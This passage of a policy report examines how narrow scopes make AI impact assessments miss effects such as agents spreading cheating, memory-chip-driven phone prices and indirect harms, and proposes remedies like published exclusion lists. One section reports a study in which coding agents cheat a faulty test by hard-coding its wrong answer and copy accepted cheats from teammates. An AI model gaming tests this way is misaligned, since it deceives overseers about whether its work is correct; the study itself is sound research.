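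The third study came out of President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required the Defense Department to have the National Academies study how AI could increase or reduce biological threats. The order mentioned AI models trained on biological data as one example. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) dealt mainly with such specialised tools, which predict or design molecules. It gave little attention to general chatbots or to whether one could coach a beginner through making a weapon.

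The committee found that the tools could design simple things such as toxins, but none could design a new virus from scratch. Six months later, in September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 worked. The work fell within the committee's scope and made its finding partly out of date, although the researchers had modelled their designs on a known virus with only 11 genes, far simpler than the viruses that cause human epidemics.

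A development in general chatbots fell outside the 2025 committee's scope. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The committee's conclusions about specialised tools may all be sound, but a reader who took them as a full assessment of AI and biological weapons would have missed the risk that most worried the companies.

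### When the questions are the scope

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025. More than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from AI companies answer questions each month, as do a group of forecasters with strong records and a sample of the public. The institute has also supplied forecasts for the Safety Report.

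The institute's list of questions sets this panel's scope, the way a charge does for a committee. In the first results, published in November 2025, the typical expert expected AI to use 7% of American electricity in 2030 and 15% of American adults to use AI for companionship daily by then. Such answers are easy to check, which is the method's great strength. Experts can explain their answers, but they cannot forecast an effect that is not on the list.

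The panel was asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The typical expert gave this a chance of about 60% by 2040. OpenAI had produced a proof of one of them, the Yang–Mills problem, by November 2026. A single event cannot show that the 60% forecast was wrong, but the panel had named the possibility, and readers could see that experts did not expect it so soon.

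The headline questions in that first release did not include the price of phones, which AI has since helped to push up. The panelists made no mistake about phone prices, because they weren't asked about them. A monthly survey can add the question as soon as someone thinks of it.

### Assessments of a single system

The panels above study AI across a country or the world. Another kind of AI impact assessment covers a single system in a single use, and the organisation that builds or uses the system usually carries it out.

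Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act, the main European law on AI, is the best-known legal duty of this kind. It applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a public benefit. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge credit or to price life and health insurance must carry out the assessment before they first use a system. They have to describe:

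1. the process in which they will use the system;
2. how long and how often they will use it;
3. the kinds of people whom its use is likely to affect;
4. the specific harms that those people may suffer;
5. how humans will oversee the system;
6. what they will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

They must report the results to a national regulator and update them when something changes. The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed in 2026 to postpone it, along with its other rules for the listed high-risk uses, until 2 December 2027.

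An Article 27 assessment covers one organisation's use of one system. An office that uses a chatbot to draft routine letters does not have to assess it, because that use is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI*, a brief by a European committee of computer scientists, that the Act only partly addresses the risks that arise because AI agents can interact with other agents and change unpredictably.

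Two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42005 in 2025 as voluntary guidance for organisations anywhere. It includes a wider range of people, since assessors consider effects on individuals, groups and whole societies. They also consider both intended uses and foreseeable misuse. Each assessment still covers a single AI system, and the organisation decides what belongs to that system.

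Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire of more than 100 questions that federal departments must complete before they use software to make or help make administrative decisions. The answers produce a score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum, which puts the system in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. If the department earns at least 80% of the available marks for reducing risk, the tool takes 15% off the score. A system with a raw score of 58% would be at Level III, but good safeguards would bring it down to Level II. A person must make the final decision only at Levels III and IV.

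The Canadian questionnaire covers effects on rights, health, economic interests and the environment. It is the most definite of the three, because the same answers always produce the same level. The rule does not apply to national security systems. Like the other two, the questionnaire leads officials to count the effects of the system they are assessing, so effects that many systems produce together don't fit easily into the answers.

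### What one agent's record did not predict

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) shows that a test of one AI agent can be a very poor predictor of how a group will behave. In the experiment, Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by writing a program that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

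Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw only honest work in the file, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

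An assessor who tested one agent and found a 7% chance of cheating would expect about one agent to cheat in a team of 16. At that rate, 69% of teams would have at least one cheat. If the other 15 agents then saw its cheating accepted and cheated at the 94% rate, about 15 of the 16 would be cheating in the next round.

The agents probably copied a teammate's cheat both because it showed them a method that worked and because its label implied that the cheat was allowed. Vaid tested the effect of the label by changing nothing else. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the label included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The rules of acceptance mattered even without a cheat to copy. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated.

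Checking each piece of work separately did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat cheated too. Warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the check had already accepted it.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. None of the work was labelled. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

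The experiments were limited to programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The effect also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so a test of one Claude agent would have been a good guide to how a team of them would behave. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. An assessor cannot know in advance which models will behave the same way in a group as they do alone.

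An organisation that runs its own team of agents could assess the whole team as one system, and might then find the problem. Nothing in the European, Canadian or ISO rules would prevent this. But this doesn't work when the agents belong to different organisations. If a bank's agent learns a shortcut from a supplier's agent, each company may accurately assess its own system, but neither assessment will include the shortcut.

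### The price of a phone

The second example, competition for memory chips, does not depend on how AI behaves. Data centres need very large amounts of fast memory, and three companies (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) make most of the world's memory chips. A new factory takes years to build, so when these companies turn more production over to data centres, makers of phones and computers have to compete for what is left.

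*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, December 2026) gives figures from the market research firm IDC. IDC says supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity. It expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026, and shipments of both phones and personal computers to fall by about 14%. Cheap phones are affected most. IDC expects shipments of phones priced under $200 to fall by two-thirds, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

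These are forecasts, and memory prices rose and fell sharply long before the AI boom. Still, this is a clear case of an indirect effect, in which someone who has never used AI pays more for a phone because companies in another industry are building data centres. If cheap phones become scarce, fewer people in poor countries will get online, which would widen the gap in access to AI that the UN panel describes.

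No assessment of a single system could show how AI's use of memory affects phone buyers. Suppose a million organisations each run one AI system, and together the systems use half of the world's memory supply. Each system then uses one two-millionth of the supply. A hospital that assessed its own system would correctly report no effect on phone buyers, as would every other organisation, yet the combined effect would be large. An Article 27 assessment would leave out phone buyers from the start, because they are not among the people affected by the hospital's use of the system.

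### Which bodies have taken these effects up

There is a good case for keeping impact assessments narrow. They protect the people whom a particular decision affects. A hospital has no expertise in the market for memory chips, and a law that made every hospital forecast phone prices would produce useless forecasts. Other bodies should deal with shortages, wars and the behaviour of large groups of agents, but this arrangement works only if those bodies exist and do the work. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission could truthfully say that heat in the Connecticut River was outside its responsibility, but that did not help the three states that wanted someone to consider it.

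Of the topics left out, military AI is the one most clearly covered elsewhere. The UN General Assembly excluded it from the scientific panel's scope, but had already passed a separate resolution on military AI in December 2024 that covered the risks of an arms race and of miscalculation. Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons for years under a treaty on conventional weapons. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert group that the Dutch government set up, reported in 2025. But military AI has no permanent scientific panel that reports every year, as the UN panel does on civilian AI.

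The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body, wrote in July 2026 that tests of single agents cannot detect risks that emerge among many, and that evaluators should examine a model together with its tools, surroundings and users. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes "Multi-Agent Stability" among ten principles for managing AI agents. But the UN panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, and the Singapore document offers a principle rather than a test. None of the three single-system assessments described above requires anyone to test agents together.

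Institutions have less reason to study the memory shortage than the other subjects in this section. The UN panel listed the global AI supply chain, including chip manufacturing, among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It also noted that a few companies control the chips and computing power for AI, and that even firms outside the AI industry pay more as a result. The detailed figures on phones come from IDC, which sells its research to the industry. National statistical offices record phone prices but do not work out how much of the increase is due to AI. A competition authority can act if memory manufacturers fix prices, but not if prices rise only because data centres are willing to pay more.

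## Ways to catch effects outside the scope

Five remedies could catch effects such as the rise in phone prices without asking one panel to study everything. Widening a panel's charge is not reliable, since broad panels have missed effects too. Most of the evidence for the five remedies is that people have used them, and there is little evidence that panels using them missed less than others.

### Publishing what the study leaves out

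The cheapest remedy is a published list of exclusions. It works like this:

1. While the sponsor and the panel settle the scope, staff write down every effect that anyone suggests, including those the panel rejects.
2. The panel gives a reason for each rejection, such as missing data, a lack of expertise or a limit on the sponsor's powers.
3. Staff ask the body best placed to study each item whether it will do so.
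4. The panel prints the list next to its main forecast, and writes "nobody" wherever no body has agreed.

Charney's climate panel and the 2026 International AI Safety Report both explained why they excluded some topics and pointed to other bodies. Panels tend to skip the third step, checking that someone else will do the work.

The best evidence that expert panels should publish a list of what they didn't assess comes from panels that published none. For example, ALPAC's readers took its verdict to cover every use of machine translation.

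A published list of the effects a sponsor chose not to examine takes a few days of staff time to prepare and may embarrass the sponsor. The list can't include an effect that nobody has thought of, so panels need ways of hearing from more people.

### Asking outsiders before the work starts

In open scoping, outsiders comment on the boundary of a study before the work begins. US federal agencies have done this under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970, which requires them to assess the environmental effects of certain actions before approving them. For a major project, the process traditionally ran as follows:

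1. The agency published a notice that it intended to prepare an environmental impact statement.
2. Residents, states, companies and campaign groups told the agency which effects it should examine.
3. The agency settled the scope and wrote a draft.
4. Outsiders commented on the draft, and the agency answered them in the final version.
5. Anyone with legal standing who thought the agency had left out something important could sue.

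According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Federal Agencies Overhaul Longstanding NEPA Regulations*, government-wide rules from 1978 required agencies to seek comments on both the scope and the draft.

In one notable case, NEPA widened the range of effects an agency had to consider. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission could refuse to consider heat in the Connecticut River. In 1971 a federal appeals court held that NEPA obliged the Commission to consider environmental harm other than radiation. The statute deserves more credit for this change than the public comments do. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, judge that the requirements courts and regulators added to the short statute often improved decisions but also frustrated developers, including some whose projects would have helped the environment.

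The Supreme Court has since reduced what an agency must cover. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, had approved an 88-mile line in Utah that would connect an oil-producing area to the national rail network, so that its crude could reach Gulf Coast refineries. The Board studied the effects of building and running the railway. Eagle County, in Colorado, and several environmental groups sued because it had not analysed the effects of the extra drilling and refining. An appeals court agreed with them, reasoning that the whole purpose of the line was to increase oil production and that the Board could refuse permission.

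On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, particularly those outside its authority that other people would start. Agencies can still study such effects, and courts should usually accept their decision about where to stop. An agency might still have to study distant effects of the project itself, such as polluted water that harms fish many miles downstream.

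Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result for a different reason. In their view, the Board could not lawfully reject the railway over harm done by the oil it carried, so the Board did not need to analyse that harm.

The Court's majority assumed that other agencies would review the drilling and the refining. Kranz and Perls object that the Court gave no evidence for this, and they warn that more projects may become exempt from review. A panel makes the same mistake when it assumes, without asking, that another body will study what it left out.

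Open scoping has also shrunk. In January 2026, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality finalized its repeal of the government-wide rules in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). The public can still comment on notices of intent, but the law firm Van Ness Feldman reports that further comment on scope and on drafts now varies by agency and is largely discretionary.

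The main drawback is delay. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Limits Scope of NEPA's Analysis* (2025) quotes the Court's complaint that NEPA had become "a blunt and haphazard tool employed by project opponents". Such obstruction is less of a concern for a forecasting panel, which does not approve projects, so opponents could not use its scope to stop a railway. A panel might spend 30 days collecting comments and a few weeks reading them. At the National Academies, this would have to happen before staff and sponsor agree on the statement of task.

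Comments would still come mostly from organised interests and from people already worried about an effect. More knowledge may not be enough either, because someone also has to ask how it affects the forecast. OTA's own advisers, for example, knew about teamwork by computer.

### Asking how one development changes another

Cross-impact analysis makes panellists answer that question for every pair of developments on a list. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, two American forecasters, devised it in 1966 and first used it in a promotional game for an aluminium company. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, describes the usual procedure:

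1. The panel lists possible events, typically between 10 and 40.
2. Experts estimate the probability of each event by a given year.
3. For each pair, they estimate how the probability of one event would change if the other happened.
4. A computer picks an event at random, uses a random number to decide whether it happens, and adjusts the odds of the others.
5. The computer continues until it has decided every event, then repeats the whole exercise many times. The share of runs in which an event happens is its new probability.
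6. The panel makes one event certain and runs the program again to see what else changes.

In Gordon's chemical industry example, the probability of falling returns on research rose from 20% to 29% when government intervention in innovation was assumed to be certain.

A two-event example shows how the questions can expose a mistake. Suppose a postal panel in 1982 considered these events, with invented probabilities:

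- Event A: most large companies use computerised mailing lists by 1990. The panel gives this a 60% chance.
- Event B: mail volume grows by more than 3% a year during the 1980s. The panel gives this a 30% chance.

The panel has put the chance of A at 60% and the chance of B at 30%. The chairman asks how likely B would be if A happened, and a panellist says 60%, because the lists would make it cheaper to advertise by post. These three estimates cannot all be right. If A happens in 60 of 100 imagined futures, and B happens in 60% of those, then B happens in at least 36 of the 100, not 30. If the panel keeps its estimate of A, it must either raise its estimate of B to at least 36% or lower the panellist's figure to 50% or less.

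Suppose the panel keeps the 60% and also thinks that B would have a 20% chance without A. The overall probability of B is then

P(B) = P(A) × P(B if A) + P(not A) × P(B if not A) = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44

The panel's estimate of rapid growth in the mail rises from 30% to 44%. This method would have made OTA's experts consider whether mailing lists would increase the mail, but only if someone had included mailing lists as an event. Gordon warns that the analysis leaves out any influence missing from the list of events.

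The method has been widely used. Consultants applied it to air traffic in Paris from 1974 to 1990, and the CIA used it to study the future of Rhodesia. But Gordon says nobody has proved that people estimate these conditional probabilities more accurately than simple ones. He says the method helps experts notice contradictions in their own views.

It is also tedious. At two minutes per judgment, a panellist would need 3 hours to make the 90 judgments required for ten events, and 52 hours to make the 1,560 required for 40. The usual method leaves out cases in which three or more events act together.

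A later system, SciCast, reduced the work by letting forecasters link only the questions they thought were related. In an example from George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts science and technology events and innovations* (2014), if forecasters raised their estimate of how many bee colonies would die over the winter, the system automatically lowered the linked forecast for the cherry harvest.

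### Watching for warning signs

A panel that reports once cannot use anything it learns afterwards. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a National Academies report, therefore proposed a forecast that people would keep updating. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon's research office, which wanted fewer technological surprises, sponsored the report.

The committee explained how this might work in the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010):

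1. Experts and members of the public write stories about possible futures, including unlikely ones with very large effects.
2. Experts work backwards from each story to the events that would have to come first.
3. They choose some of these events as signposts. A signpost must be recognisable, so that reasonable people would agree on whether it had happened, and important enough that an organisation would have to respond.
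4. Staff and software watch for the signposts.
5. The team compares its forecasts with events and changes its methods.

A forecast can cross sector boundaries more easily if it starts with a story about people's lives instead of a list of technologies. The committee also wanted to include outsiders because specialists can overlook solutions from neighbouring fields. It thought the system would have failed if every story came true.

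The government does not appear to have built the system as the committee described it. A pilot called Signtific already existed, but the committee found its output useless for forecasting. The data lacked detail and did not record which region or culture each idea came from. The committee still recommended that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies build a full version.

The intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, later tried something similar. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* describes a programme planned for June 2013 to June 2015, in which about 10,000 experts would forecast about 1,000 events a year. SciCast, which was part of the programme, had lost its main funding and stopped running by January 2016, according to Wikipedia's *SciCast*.

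For *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* (2016), Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta interviewed staff at 11 federal agencies and offices. Staff still wanted software that would alert them when a measurement passed a set threshold, six years after the committee proposed such tracking. Many distrusted automated tools, and they wanted help keeping up with current technology more than they wanted forecasts. There is therefore no record of results for judging the committee's full system.

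It would also have been the most expensive of the five remedies. The committee estimated that a first version would cost $5–10 million to build and maintain, with $1–2 million to start. The team would include a leader and up to 12 experts.

### Reopening a report when something happens

An ordinary panel can borrow the idea of a signpost without running a permanent system. Its sponsor would revise the report when a particular event occurred, as well as on a fixed date:

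1. When the panel reports, it lists the events that would undermine its forecasts or make an excluded effect important.
2. The sponsor assigns someone to watch for each one.
3. If one happens, a few panel members write a short note about what has changed. The sponsor pays them in advance to remain available.
4. The sponsor decides whether to reopen the study.

Some agencies already start forecasts in response to events such as research results, new products, steep falls in cost and waves of company takeovers. Sylak-Glassman and colleagues compare this approach to a fire alarm, and scheduled work, such as the government's yearly energy outlook, to a police patrol. In AI, the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach was also a response to an event.

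Mail volume suggests how a trigger for reviewing a forecast could help. OTA's main case had volume reaching 118 billion pieces in 1990, but the Postal Service handled about 119 billion in 1983, the year after the study came out. If OTA had promised to review its forecast when volume passed 118 billion, Congress would have had a warning seven years before 1990. OTA was still open and could have revised the forecast.

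Events are a poor guide to slow change. If companies hire slightly fewer trainees each year, for example, no single event marks the decline. Panels therefore need numerical thresholds as well as events to prompt a review, and a set date for checking the forecast even if neither has prompted one. The sponsor has to keep some money in reserve. At the National Academies, the original contract should cover any revision, because a later substantive change to a project needs every sponsor's consent.

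### Objections

Sponsors will object first to the cost. The persistent forecasting system would have cost as much as 10 to 20 typical OTA assessments, before overheads and without allowing for inflation. But a list of exclusions costs very little and can show where the more expensive methods are worth using. A sponsor could apply cross-impact analysis to ten events instead of 40, and pay for continuous monitoring only where a surprise would be very damaging. In a study that has to finish in a few months, even a short comment period may take too much time from the analysis, and a list of exclusions may be all there is time for.

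Looking beyond the scope can produce vague warnings, like OTA's in 1981 about "working patterns". A panel can use the committee's test for signposts to make them more specific, for example replacing "working patterns" with the share of office workers who answer messages after 8 p.m. Some effects, such as a loss of trust between colleagues, have no agreed measure. The panel should still name them and say that it cannot forecast their size.

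The hardest objection is that nobody may be responsible for acting on what the panel finds. By Sotomayor's reasoning, collecting information that an agency cannot lawfully use wastes time and money. That is a good reason to keep an agency's review of one project narrow, but a panel that advises a government has readers who can change the law. NEPA, for example, gave the Atomic Energy Commission a duty that it did not have in 1969. Legislators ignore many reports, however, so the panel should send each item marked "nobody" to a particular committee and ask for an answer.

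### A worked charge: accounting jobs to 2031

Suppose that in early 2027 the US Department of Labor asks a panel to forecast the "effects of AI agents on accounting jobs to 2031". An accounting agent might match invoices to payments, ask a client for missing receipts and draft a tax return, with little human help.

Read strictly, the charge covers one kind of software, one occupation, one kind of effect and about five years. The department's remit also limits it to the United States. The panel would consider a matter outside these limits if it could change the forecast of American accounting jobs and members could get evidence about it.

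| Left out by the wording | Could it change the jobs forecast? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Extra demand when accounting becomes cheaper | Yes, it could offset many of the losses | Bring in |
| Work that firms send to lower-wage countries | Yes, firms can choose between agents and staff abroad | Bring in |
| Rules about who must check an audit or a tax return | Yes, they determine how much work people must do | Bring in |
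| Bookkeeping clerks, and business owners who do their own accounts | Yes, agents may move work between them and accountants | Bring in |
| Training of junior accountants | Slightly before 2031, and much more afterwards | Bring in partly |
| Errors and cheating that spread between different companies' agents | Only if a scandal leads to stricter rules | Leave out, but watch |
| Many companies' reliance on a few AI suppliers | Only after a large failure | Leave out, but watch |
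| Tax avoidance, other office jobs, jobs abroad, electricity and memory chips | Very little | Leave out |

The panel has to consider demand, or it could repeat OTA's mistake about the mail. Suppose agents cut the hours in a typical piece of accounting work by 40%. If the amount of work stays the same, the country needs 40% fewer accountants. If lower prices lead customers to buy 30% more work, it needs only 22% fewer (1.3 × 0.6 = 0.78). The amount of work would have to grow by 67% to prevent any loss of jobs.

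Training is an exception. A junior accountant hired in 2027 may not be ready to run large audits until the 2030s, so a fall in hiring would barely affect the supply of senior accountants by 2031. But firms will make those hiring decisions within the panel's five-year forecast period, while the Department of Labor can still help by supporting apprenticeships.

The panel would also ask one cross-impact question, how a large scandal caused by agents would change its forecast. It could answer this without testing any agents. The revised charge might read:

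> Forecast how AI agents will change the number and kinds of jobs for accountants, auditors and bookkeeping clerks in the United States to 2031. Allow for changes in demand, work sent abroad and professional rules. Calculate the supply of experienced accountants to 2040 under stated assumptions about junior hiring.

The sponsor would reopen the study if a regulator accepted an audit that no person had checked, or if hiring of junior accountants fell by 30% in a year. It would check the forecast in 2029 even if neither happened.

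The panel would then publish this exclusion list:

| Not studied | Reason | Body to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and cheating that spread between different companies' agents | Needs experiments with groups of agents | Nobody has this task. The National Institute of Standards and Technology could take it on. |
| Reliance on a few AI suppliers | Concerns the whole financial system | Financial Stability Oversight Council |
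| Tax avoidance and tax revenue | Needs confidential tax records | Treasury Department |
| Other American office jobs | Each occupation has its own rules and customers | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Accounting jobs in other countries | Outside the department's remit | International Labour Organization |
| Electricity used by data centres | Accounting accounts for a tiny share | Energy Information Administration |
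| Memory shortages and phone prices | Accounting accounts for a tiny share | Nobody |
| Number of accounting jobs after 2031 | Depends on technology and rules that the panel cannot forecast | Nobody, unless the department commissions another study |

Before the work started, the department would publish the list for 30 days so that accountants, software companies and clients could add to it. Staff would ask each named body whether it accepted the task, and change its entry to "nobody" if it refused.
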